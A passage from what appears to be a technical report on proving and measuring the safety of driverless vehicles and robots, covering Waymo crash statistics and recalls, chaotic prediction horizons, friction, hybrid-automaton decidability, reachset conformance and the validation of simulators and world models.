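The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but a driverless fleet receives new software every few weeks or months. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each.

Suppose Waymo uses a new version of its driving software for nine weeks. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the version would cover about 36 million miles. If it made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about eight crashes with serious injuries, and the company would notice. If it only tripled Waymo's present rate of such crashes, the expected number would be about 1.2, with a 30 per cent chance of none. Another version would probably have replaced it before the company had enough data to detect the increase.

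The places where a fleet drives also change. When Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, it reported that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, while its cars had none. A fleet with human-level risk would also have none about three times in ten. The reductions in airbag deployments and in injuries of any kind were statistically significant, so the Atlanta data provide good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about severe ones.

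Motorways are a bigger change, because both analyses exclude them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled software in up to 3,871 vehicles because it may let them enter and drive in motorway construction zones, as described in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) from the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are little evidence of how the vehicles handle roadworks at motorway speed. Waymo also acknowledges that none of the cities in its comparison gets appreciable snow.

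*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that engineers with a world model at least have their assumptions in writing. But nobody can tell from a crash rate whether the rate applies to a snowy street.

### Harm while the evidence comes in

The rule of three also indicates how many people would die during the test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as American drivers would kill about three people, and one three times as dangerous would kill about nine unless its operator stopped sooner. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, whatever the rate is.

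People who never agreed to take part bear some of this risk. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber development car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and that a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes closed long before anyone could compare their death rates with those of human drivers. According to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour hit a student in Santa Monica. The student had minor injuries.

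Delaying release also leads to deaths, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But this argument applies only if the cars are better, and crash data can't establish that before release, so the first miles need some other justification.

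Waymo doesn't rely on outcomes alone either. It describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and bases each release on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, supported by evidence from tests, simulation and other sources. Outcomes can therefore confirm or refute the judgement made before release, but they can't replace it.

### Which part failed

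A count of crashes also doesn't identify what went wrong. The program may have disobeyed its specification, the specification may have been wrong, a domain assumption may have been false, or the requirement may not have been what people wanted. Regulators and investigators don't sort failures this way, so this report's classification of the next three failures is an interpretation of their documents.

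On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the far side. By mid-November Waymo knew of 12 citations for related behaviour.

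Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August had changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car set off again to clear the way.

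This looks like a fault in the specification. "Wait for a school bus that is loading" and "don't obstruct a bus" are both sensible rules, but the cars could rank the second above the first, and Waymo's fix reversed that order. The program also contributed, because the new prediction software made an error, but that error would have done no harm if the rules had been in the right order.

A formal check could well have found this fault. The model checkers that Fisher and colleagues use try every combination of an agent's beliefs, so they would include a run in which the car believes both that the bus is loading and that it is in the way. Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, because it caused no collisions in roughly 18 million miles. The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September to mid-November 2025, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. Waymo and the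 authorities noticed the fault because they were also counting traffic violations, which are much more common than injuries.

The next failure happened after the fix, on 12 January 2026 in Austin. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause.

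The false domain assumption here was that remote assistants answer such questions correctly. The software seems to have behaved as designed, since it stopped, requested help and acted on the reply. One could also fault the specification for letting a single answer override what the car's cameras showed, but the car requested help because its reading of the scene was uncertain. An engineer who modelled only the street would have missed this failure, because the false assumption was about an employee more than a thousand miles away.

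Reports of Waymo vehicles passing school buses continued. GovTech quotes a complaint from the Austin school district that one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes a further incident on 25 March 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a finding.

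Measurement was most useful here. Waymo had a plausible explanation and a remedy that followed from it, and an analyst checking the new order of rules would probably have approved it. Counting the continuing incidents showed that the explanation didn't cover every way a car could pass a bus, but didn't identify what was missing.

In the third failure, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road, possibly too deep to cross, might slow down without stopping. Waymo recalled the software for this reason, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The sensors evidently worked. The behaviour happened only on faster roads, which suggests a deliberate rule rather than a malfunction, perhaps written because a car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind. If so, either the specification was wrong to treat slowing down as enough, or its writers assumed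 that water on such roads is usually shallow. If the cars were supposed to stop and didn't, the program was at fault, and verification should have caught the error.

None of the three is a clear case of a program disobeying a correct specification, the only kind of failure that verification alone rules out. Three cases from one company are too few to generalise from, and companies may catch most failures of this kind before release.

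The bus incidents also raise the question of which requirement the fleet should meet. In Austin on 12 January, six vehicles passed the bus, and Waymo's was the only one that the NTSB identifies as automated. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The fleet may well meet a requirement to be less dangerous than human drivers, even around buses, but it has repeatedly failed a requirement that no car pass a school bus while children are getting on or off, however often human drivers do the same. Driving more miles cannot show which requirement people want. NHTSA in effect chose the stricter one when it began investigating in October 2025 over a single incident in which nobody was hurt.

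## How far ahead physical consequences can be computed

Even if people agree on a requirement and the model's laws of physics are correct, someone still has to work out what those laws imply. Jilk doubted that anyone could do this far enough ahead, because of chaos and because problems such as the motion of three bodies that attract each other have no general formula. Robots raise further difficulties because they touch things, which involves friction, and switch between modes of operation, which can make questions about their future undecidable.

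### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, is a simple example. Two double pendulums released from almost the same position move almost identically for a short time and then quite differently.

If the initial error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is about δ·e^(λt). Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error one can tolerate, gives the prediction horizon

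t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

which Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, call the predictability time. The rate λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent.

Suppose λ is 1 per second and the tolerance is 1 metre. An initial error of 1 millimetre then limits prediction to about 6.9 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to 1 micrometre, extends this only to 13.8 seconds. The computer's precision also matters, as *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) points out. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. If the only error were a rounding error that started at 10⁻¹⁶ metres, the limit would be about 37 seconds.

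An imperfect model adds a new error at every step, and chaos amplifies these errors too. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) estimates that, even with perfect starting measurements, the prediction horizon of a model learned from data ranges from almost nothing to about 10/λ, depending on how closely the model fits its training data. If λ is 1 per second, the horizon is at most about 10 seconds.

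Adding detail to a model can shorten its horizon. *Hamiltonian dynamics, nanosystems, and nonequilibrium statistical mechanics* estimates a very high λ for colliding particles. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies an error in its path by roughly 200. After 13 collisions, or about two billionths of a second, the error has grown by a factor of 10³⁰. A model that tracked every molecule in the shuttle's tyres would almost immediately fail to predict their paths, although the tyre pressure hardly changes from one day to the next.

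Errors don't grow exponentially in every system. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, works out how the small errors that a model makes at each step accumulate:

- if the system amplifies errors, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as in the formula above;
- if it neither amplifies nor shrinks them, the total error grows in proportion to time;
- if it shrinks them, the total error stays below a fixed limit.

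Suppose a robot arm's controller halves any error in position at each step, while each step adds at most 1 millimetre of new error. The total error then settles at no more than 2 millimetres, however long the arm runs. Differences in how errors grow or shrink are also why astronomers can forecast eclipses millennia ahead, while weather forecasts fail after about two weeks.

A braking shuttle amplifies errors very little. If its speed is 10.1 metres per second instead of 10, it needs an extra 20 centimetres to stop, and once it has stopped the error no longer grows.

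### Measuring again instead of predicting further

A machine that can keep measuring doesn't need long predictions. Cecconi and colleagues describe a scheme for tracking a chaotic system by taking a new measurement whenever the error reaches the tolerance. With λ at 1 per second, a tolerance of 1 metre and measurements accurate to 1 millimetre, the system needs a new measurement every 6.9 seconds on average. Each measurement has to reduce the error a thousandfold, which takes about 10 bits of information, so tracking needs only about 1.4 bits per second, far less than even a cheap sensor supplies.

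Robots often correct themselves much more frequently than this. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers that measure the robot's state and recalculate its plan about 1,000 times a second. In a thousandth of a second, an error that grows at 1 per second increases by only 0.1 per cent. Engineers can also choose motions for which λ is low, as in *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (2024). If λ is negative, the effects of the robot's starting state and of any small disturbance fade over time.

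If measurements are limited, the machine also needs a good estimate of how far ahead it can predict. Wang tested this on a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables and a fixed number of observations. The same model made every forecast, and only the timing of the observations differed. When the timing came from a model that estimated error growth accurately, forecast errors exceeded the tolerance 10 per cent of the time in a typical run. Another model overestimated the growth about threefold, which made the observations too frequent and used them up, and errors then exceeded the tolerance 63 per cent of the time.

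This is a good reply to the objection from chaos, but measuring helps only while a correction is still possible. The shuttle on the icy street could measure its speed perfectly and still hit the pedestrian, because it was already braking as hard as it could. Its computer has to predict at least as many seconds ahead as the shuttle takes to stop.

Many safety requirements also don't depend on the exact path. Nobody can predict where the tip of a double pendulum will be in a minute, but it will never be farther from the pivot than the combined length of the two rods. Anyone standing farther away than that is safe from it, and the proof doesn't involve λ.

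But computing with sets of states doesn't remove the problem by itself. If an engineer computes the reachable set of a chaotic system step by step, starting from an uncertainty of 1 millimetre, the set also grows to about a metre in 6.9 seconds. Something has to stop the growth, such as a rod of fixed length or a conserved quantity. Wang proves that a model can predict an exactly conserved quantity indefinitely. If the model violates the conservation law slightly at each step, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

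### The same push, 2,000 times

Pushing a block across a table takes only a few seconds, but friction makes the result hard to predict. In *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (2016), Yu, Bauza and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an industrial robot use a steel rod to push a square steel block 9 centimetres wide. The robot repeated the same slow, off-centre, 15-centimetre push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces: the hard plastics ABS and Delrin, plywood, and rubbery polyurethane. It could position the rod to within 0.1 millimetres, and cameras located the block to within 0.5 millimetres.

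The block's final position nevertheless varied, with a standard deviation of 3.4 millimetres on Delrin and 11.7 on polyurethane. Its final angle varied by 1.3 to 4.5 degrees. On ABS the final positions formed at least three clusters instead of a single bell curve. A standard model of pushing predicted one final position, 6 to 47 millimetres from the average result, depending on the surface.

Friction also changed during the experiments. After 100 passes of the block, Delrin had 22 per cent less friction than when it was new. On polyurethane the coefficient of friction rose from about 0.3 at low speed to about 1.0 at high speed, although under the usual law of friction, speed should make no difference.

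For *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) repeated more than 300 different pushes 100 times each. The variation was between 10 and 40 per cent of the expected movement. Some pushes brought the block to nearly the same place every time, while others scattered it or produced separate clusters. They trained a statistical model to predict both the average result and the spread, so that a robot can choose the more predictable pushes. The model outperformed the standard equations after about 100 examples and stopped improving at around 1,000, which took about five minutes of pushing to collect.

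Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, re-examined the 2,000-push runs and attributed most of the variation to the block's orientation on the table rather than to randomness in friction. After each push, the robot had dragged the block back to the middle of the table without turning it to face the same way. Friction on these surfaces depends on direction, so pushes that were identical relative to the block were not identical relative to the table. The cycle of pushing and dragging also repeatedly turned the block towards certain directions, which produced the clusters.

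Once Ma and Rodriguez took the starting direction into account, most of the errors became much smaller:

| Surface | Position: spread in Yu and colleagues' data | Position: error with known direction | Angle: spread in Yu and colleagues' data | Angle: error with known direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delrin | 3.4 mm | 1.8 mm | 1.3° | 1.3° |
| ABS | 5.5 mm | 3.6 mm | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Plywood | 8.1 mm | 3.5 mm | 4.2° | 2.1° |
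| Polyurethane | 11.7 mm | 1.7 mm | 4.5° | 1.1° |

The position errors with known direction combine the figures Ma and Rodriguez give for two axes. They attribute the remaining variation to wear and uneven surfaces, and call the variability "explainable but inevitable in practice".

The result gives some support to Jilk, because adding a variable the model had left out made its predictions much better. A robot in a kitchen won't usually know the direction of the table's grain or how worn the table is, and it may not know where the weight is inside an object. *Omnipush* (Bauza, Alet and colleagues, 2019) recorded 250 pushes of each of 250 objects, some with added weights, and found that objects of the same shape moved differently when the weight was in a different place.

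But a robot that only has to keep a block on a table doesn't need these facts. It can keep the block several centimetres from the edge, or push it a centimetre at a time and check its position after each push.

### Equations with no solution, or several

To calculate how objects move when they touch, engineers often treat them as perfectly rigid and assume that sliding friction is a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. The mathematician Paul Painlevé showed in 1895 that these assumptions can lead to a contradiction.

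Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, explain this with a rod that is falling over while its lower tip slides along a table. The tip's upward acceleration is

b + pN

where N is the force with which the table pushes up on the tip, b is the acceleration the tip would have without that force, and p measures the effect of the force. A table can push but not pull, so N can't be negative. Normally p is positive, because pushing the tip up makes it accelerate upwards. But a larger N also means more friction, which twists the rod. If μ is large enough, then at some angles the twist drives the tip down more than N lifts it, and p becomes negative. There are then two possible problems:

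- If b is negative, the tip would move into the table without N, and any N makes this worse. The equations have no solution.
- If b is positive, the tip can lift off with N at zero, or stay on the table with N equal to −b/p, which exactly cancels b. The equations have two solutions.

For a uniform rod, p can become negative only if μ is above 4/3, which is higher than for most materials. The threshold is much lower for a rod with its mass concentrated near the middle. A related effect makes chalk judder across a blackboard and leave a dotted line.

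A real rod always does something, so the problem is in the equations. Champneys and Várkonyi show that allowing the surfaces to give slightly resolves most of the cases, though some remain ambiguous. They add that the ambiguous cases tend to occur where tiny differences in the materials or the starting state have large effects. Predicting what the rod will do might therefore require microscopic details that nobody has measured.

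Simultaneous impacts, such as two corners of a box hitting the floor together, cause a similar problem. The result depends on the order in which the forces act, which is generally unknown. Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, note that this is common in robotics. Their model returns a set of possible velocities after the impact instead of choosing one, and they prove that its solutions always come to an end. A safety proof can then cover every velocity in the set, just as it can cover every direction a pedestrian might walk.

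Rigid-body equations sometimes determine how objects move but not the forces between them. For example, they don't determine how a four-legged stool's weight is divided among its legs, because many divisions would keep it still. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in many robots, and that a simulator can obtain a single answer by treating the contacts as slightly soft. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the stool only has to stay still, but it does if a robot hand must not crush a glass, because the glass may break at one finger while the total force looks safe. A designer can avoid relying on the calculation by fitting each finger with a force sensor or a weak motor.

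### When no procedure can answer every question

When a shuttle starts to brake, it switches from one mode to another, and within each mode its speed and position change continuously. Computer scientists describe such machines as hybrid automata. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke et al., 1998) gives the example of a water tank with a valve. The water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second when the valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 when it is in the other. Whether the tank can ever overflow is a reachability question, as are most safety questions.

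Henzinger and colleagues proved that a computer can answer every reachability question about hybrid automata in which each variable changes independently, at a rate within set limits, and is reset whenever those limits change. They also proved that relaxing these conditions slightly makes the problem undecidable, for example by adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and then continue, to an automaton with ordinary clocks. Even the water tank isn't in the decidable class, because turning the valve doesn't reset the water level.

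The proof is much like the example of the shuttle that ran program Q in the background. An automaton can store a whole number n in the exact value of a variable, for instance as 1/2ⁿ, and use its modes to carry out a program's steps on such numbers. If the automaton reaches a certain state if and only if the program stops, a procedure that settled every reachability question could also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

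As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular tank won't overflow. The construction also needs perfect precision. To store the number 50 as a time of 1/2⁵⁰ seconds, a clock would have to measure intervals of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and real machines are too noisy for that.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, made the problem decidable by accepting a small numerical error δ. (This δ is a number that the engineer chooses, not the measurement error in the horizon formula.) Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, applied the method to hybrid automata, with limits on the time, the number of mode changes and the range of each variable. Their procedure always gives one of two answers:

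- "safe", which means that the system can't reach an unsafe state within those limits;
- "δ-unsafe", which means that it could reach one if the numbers in its description changed by at most δ.

The answer "safe" is exact, but "δ-unsafe" may be a false alarm. In the original proof, the shuttle stops with 1.25 metres to spare. If δ allows that gap to change by 1 centimetre, the procedure must return "safe". If δ allows a change of 2 metres, both answers are correct, and the procedure may return either.

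The small error helps because a computer can't always tell whether a number is exactly zero or extremely small. However many decimal places of the gap it calculates, if they are all zeros, a nonzero digit may still follow. With δ, it can stop as soon as it knows either that the gap is above zero or that it is below δ, and it can always establish one of these eventually. According to Gao and colleagues, the limits on time and mode changes would not be enough without δ. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) studied another definition of the tolerance, under which the problem stays undecidable.

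The method also addresses Jilk's point about problems with no general formula. Gao and colleagues used software that calculates a range of values certain to contain the true solution of a differential equation, so their conclusions are proven for the model even though nobody has a formula for its motion.

Decidable problems can still take too long to solve. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. On a desktop computer, the tool took 2.8 seconds to show that a model of a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) could not reach a given set of states within three mode changes, a problem involving 68 differential equations. A model of cancer treatment with only 10 equations took about six minutes. The tool didn't finish in a reasonable time on another system with three equations, though a different tool could handle it.

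These guarantees also hold only up to the time limit. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant, like the one Mitsch and colleagues supplied for their robot, and no procedure can find a suitable invariant for every safe system.

### Which requirements fit within the horizon

The shuttle's stop can readily be computed because it takes at most 2.5 seconds, involves one change of mode, and uses a minimum deceleration in place of a model of friction. The calculation would be much harder if the requirement concerned what happens after a collision, because a person's fall involves several impacts with friction. The requirement "No pedestrian is struck" avoids this difficulty because it is violated as soon as the shuttle touches someone.

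Grasping also usually takes only seconds, but it depends more on contact. To avoid dropping a glass, a robot needs a lower limit on friction and an upper limit on the force the glass can bear. The grip force needed at the lowest friction must be far enough below the upper limit that the robot can tighten its grip to correct a slip. It can then hold the glass without predicting exactly how the glass will move between its fingers.

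Requirements that depend on how people react differ from purely physical ones. Researchers have applied the horizon formula to daily peak electricity demand in Tunisia, and *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) presents this as a way to find an upper limit on the accuracy of any forecasting method. I think this claims too much. The estimate of λ comes from past demand, and people may change their habits when prices change. A forecaster who also knows tomorrow's weather has information that the record of demand doesn't contain.

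Markets are even harder to predict, because traders react to forecasts, much as the teenager reacted to the lamp on the shuttle's roof. Ecosystems depend on the weather, which nobody can forecast in detail beyond a couple of weeks, and on species whose behaviour has no agreed equations. To prove that driverless shuttles will never increase total road deaths, a city would have to predict whether people will give up cycling, move farther from work or start crossing the street without looking. It can watch for such changes and respond to them, but it can't calculate them before the first shuttle runs.

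Jilk's doubts about prediction are justified for requirements as broad as this one or "never harm anyone". Some long-range claims can still be proved because they don't depend on what people do. For example, the shuttle's motor is too weak to push it past 10 metres per second on a level street, whether today or next year.

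## Whether a model can be shown to match the world

The motor's top speed is also a claim about the world, so someone has to measure it. The same is true of a limit on braking, an assumption behind a runtime monitor, or a rule about how hard the car ahead can stop. These models are much smaller than the one Jilk asked for, but a proof built on one of them does not apply to a machine that does something that model excludes.

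### A definition of conformance

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define the kind of match that safety proofs need. Start the real system and the model in the same way, and give both the same commands. At each time step k, the real system could produce some set of measurements, Yₖ(real), while the model allows its reachable set, Yₖ(model). The model is reachset-conformant if

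Yₖ(real) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

for every time step and every possible test. If the model then rules out a measurement, the real system can't produce it. In practice, engineers check that every recorded measurement lies inside the model's reachable set for that moment.

This definition compares the possible states at each moment separately, not whole histories. Suppose a hanging pendulum gets one knock, to the left or to the right, and a sensor records its position twice in quick succession. The real pendulum is on the same side both times. A bad model might produce only histories in which the pendulum switches sides between readings. At each moment, both the real pendulum and the modeled one can be on either side, so the model is reachset-conformant although it never reproduces a real history.

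*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) describes two relations stricter than reachset conformance. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce every complete sequence of measurements. Simulation conformance requires it to match the system's internal state as well. Reachset conformance is enough for the shuttle's requirement, G ¬struck, because that requirement only excludes certain states. The rule that the shuttle keeps braking until it has stopped concerns the order of events, so transferring a proof of it from the model to the real shuttle requires trace conformance.

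### Widening a bound until the data fit

One way to make a model conformant is to enlarge its uncertainty until it covers all the measurements. Suppose engineers model the shuttle's full braking as a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second every second, give or take w. If the shuttle starts at 10 metres per second, its speed after t seconds should lie between

10 − (6.5 + w)t and 10 − (6.5 − w)t

They begin with w at 0.5. The model then allows speeds from 6.5 to 7 after half a second and from 3 to 4 after a full second. They record four stops:

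| Stop | Speed after 0.5 s | Speed after 1 s | Smallest w that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dry | 6.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2, dry | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3, damp | 7.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 4, wet leaves | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

Stop 1 already fits the model. Stop 2 is slightly too quick for the model, so w rises to 0.6, and stop 3 raises w to 1.2. The model now allows decelerations from 5.3 to 7.7, which agrees with the shuttle's assumption of at least 5. Stop 4 raises w to 1.9, which lowers the minimum deceleration to 4.6, so the assumption was false.

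The engineers have to redo the proof with a braking deceleration of 4.6 metres per second squared. The shuttle covers 5 metres before it brakes and 10.9 metres while braking, and a pedestrian walks 4 metres towards it in the meantime. The total is 19.9 metres, so the shuttle still stops within the sensor's 20-metre range, with about 12 centimetres to spare.

Widening w in both directions also makes the model allow a deceleration of 8.4, although the hardest recorded stop was about 7.1. A proof that standing passengers keep their balance might then fail because of braking harder than any recorded. Lützow and Althoff's method determines where to put the uncertainty, for example in the brakes, the starting speed or the speed sensor, and keeps the reachable sets as small as it can while still covering the data. They have used it to fit a model to measurements of a real vehicle.

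Engineers can fit models to a machine one part at a time. Lützow and colleagues cite results showing that reachset-conformant models of parts can combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) develops this approach. A brake supplier could therefore test its own brakes and pass on the limits it finds.

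### What a finite number of stops can establish

Conformance requires the vehicle to stop within the reachable set in every possible test, so a single stop outside the set disproves it. Testing can't prove conformance, however many stops fall inside the set, because the next one may be on ice and fall outside. Engineers can still estimate the probability that the next stop will fall inside.

Conformal prediction is a simple way to do this. Suppose the engineers record n stops, work out the smallest w that fits each one, and adopt the largest of these. If the next stop comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all n + 1 stops. The chance that it needs a larger w than all the others is therefore at most

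1/(n + 1)

Four stops give a bound that covers the next stop with a probability of at least 80 per cent, and 99 stops raise this to 99 per cent. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million would take 999,999 stops. The argument doesn't depend on how braking varies, so it holds whether the variation follows a bell curve or forms clusters, as it did in the pushing experiments.

The 99 per cent is an average over the sets of 99 stops that the engineers might have recorded, and a bound from an unlucky set covers a smaller share of future stops. If the stops are independent, the calculation behind the rule of three also applies. After 99 stops, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that their bound covers at least 97 per cent of future stops.

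Models usually have more than one adjustable bound. Lützow and colleagues prove that a model with d adjustable bounds, fitted to n recorded runs, covers on average at least 1 − d/(n + 1) of new runs. After 500 recorded runs, they can be more than 99.9999 per cent confident that their pendulum model, which has five such bounds, covers at least 95 per cent of new runs. Reaching 98 per cent coverage with the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. For an industrial robot arm, 200 short recorded movements guaranteed an average coverage of at least 97 per cent, and the fitted models covered about 98 per cent of new movements.

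They also tried fitting the bounds to some of the data, then rescaling them using conformal prediction on the rest. Coverage was similar on average but varied more. On a simulated quadcopter with 200 recorded flights, their own method covered at least 90 per cent of new flights in all 50 repetitions, while the conformal version fell short of 90 per cent in up to 12.

### When the conditions change

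These guarantees assume that future runs happen under the same conditions as the recorded ones. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report a case where this assumption failed. A pair of robot arms running a learned program for folding a T-shirt succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, the same program failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 times. They warn that changes in sunlight or background can affect a learned program even when a person wouldn't easily notice them.

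A bound that holds on average can also fail in the conditions that matter most. If one stop in 1,000 is on ice, a bound that covers 99.9 per cent of all stops may fail on every icy one. The engineers could fit a separate bound for icy streets, much as Koopman and colleagues proposed separate operating domains, but they would need data from enough icy stops.

### A tossed cube and a landing robot

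Many robots are too complicated for hand-written bounds, so engineers test them in simulators. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compares three popular simulators, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, with recordings of real collisions.

The simpler test used 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Acosta and colleagues gave each simulator the cube's real size, mass and starting motion, then searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses. Even with the best settings, the average errors were:

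| Simulator | Position error | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

A tilting test measured the real friction coefficient as 0.18. To fit the data, the three simulators needed different values, up to twice the measured one, because the setting also had to compensate for other errors in how they model contact. A parameter value that fits the data may therefore not be the true value of the physical property.

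The simulators reproduced the general motion well, but Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little. This usually caused only a small error, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces. In MuJoCo the collisions were too soft and lasted too long, and no setting fixed this for all the tosses. Acosta and colleagues couldn't find a property that distinguished the tosses that were hardest to simulate, though these often involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction.

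The other test compared 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, with simulations in Drake and MuJoCo. It covered only the 50 milliseconds around each landing, so that errors in the rest of the robot's model would have little time to build up. Both simulators captured how the load-bearing joints and the body slowed down. They did badly when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, with the simulated robot twisting more than the real one. A real foot presses on a patch of ground, which can resist twisting, while the simulators treated each contact as a point.

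Acosta and colleagues concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing and checking robots that make hard contact. That seems fair for average behaviour, but a safety proof must also cover the tosses that ended on the wrong face. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses a method suited to such a proof. It models contact as a hybrid automaton and looks for the smallest reachable sets that enclose the measurements from the real robot.

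### Ranking robots without running them

By 2025 researchers were also testing robots inside learned world models, which are neural networks that generate video. Given the robot's current camera view and its next movement, the network generates the view that should follow. The robot's control program, or policy, responds to that view with another movement, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write down the physics or build a digital copy of each object.

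For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the model's predictions on this and other tests against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled another object.

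The team also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, an instruction to grab a red block quickly made the robot touch a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team set up the scenes with real props. An imperfect model is useful for this because real trials can confirm the hazards it reveals, but finding no hazards in the model does little to show that the robot is safe.

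Researchers usually summarise the match between simulated and real success rates with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the two rates, plotted against each other for each policy, lie exactly on a rising straight line. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six, but its world model received each policy's movements in advance, so the policies didn't have to react to the generated video. *PlayWorld* (2026), which tested policies with a wide range of failures, reports 0.877.

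A high r doesn't mean that the success rates agree. If three robots succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time, a simulator that gives 10, 40 and 70 per cent has a perfect correlation but is 10 points too low each time. *DREAM* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation reconstructed from real scenes, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks but simulated success mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) instead found slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than in reality, so engineers can't assume that a simulator will underestimate success.

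Averages also hide mistakes about individual attempts. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several world models correctly predicted the success or failure of only 74 per cent of attempts. A false success and a false failure cancel out in a policy's average, but both errors would affect a robot that relied on the model to approve its next movement. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models tended to wrongly predict success after failed grasps. The paper's training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator instead of real robots.

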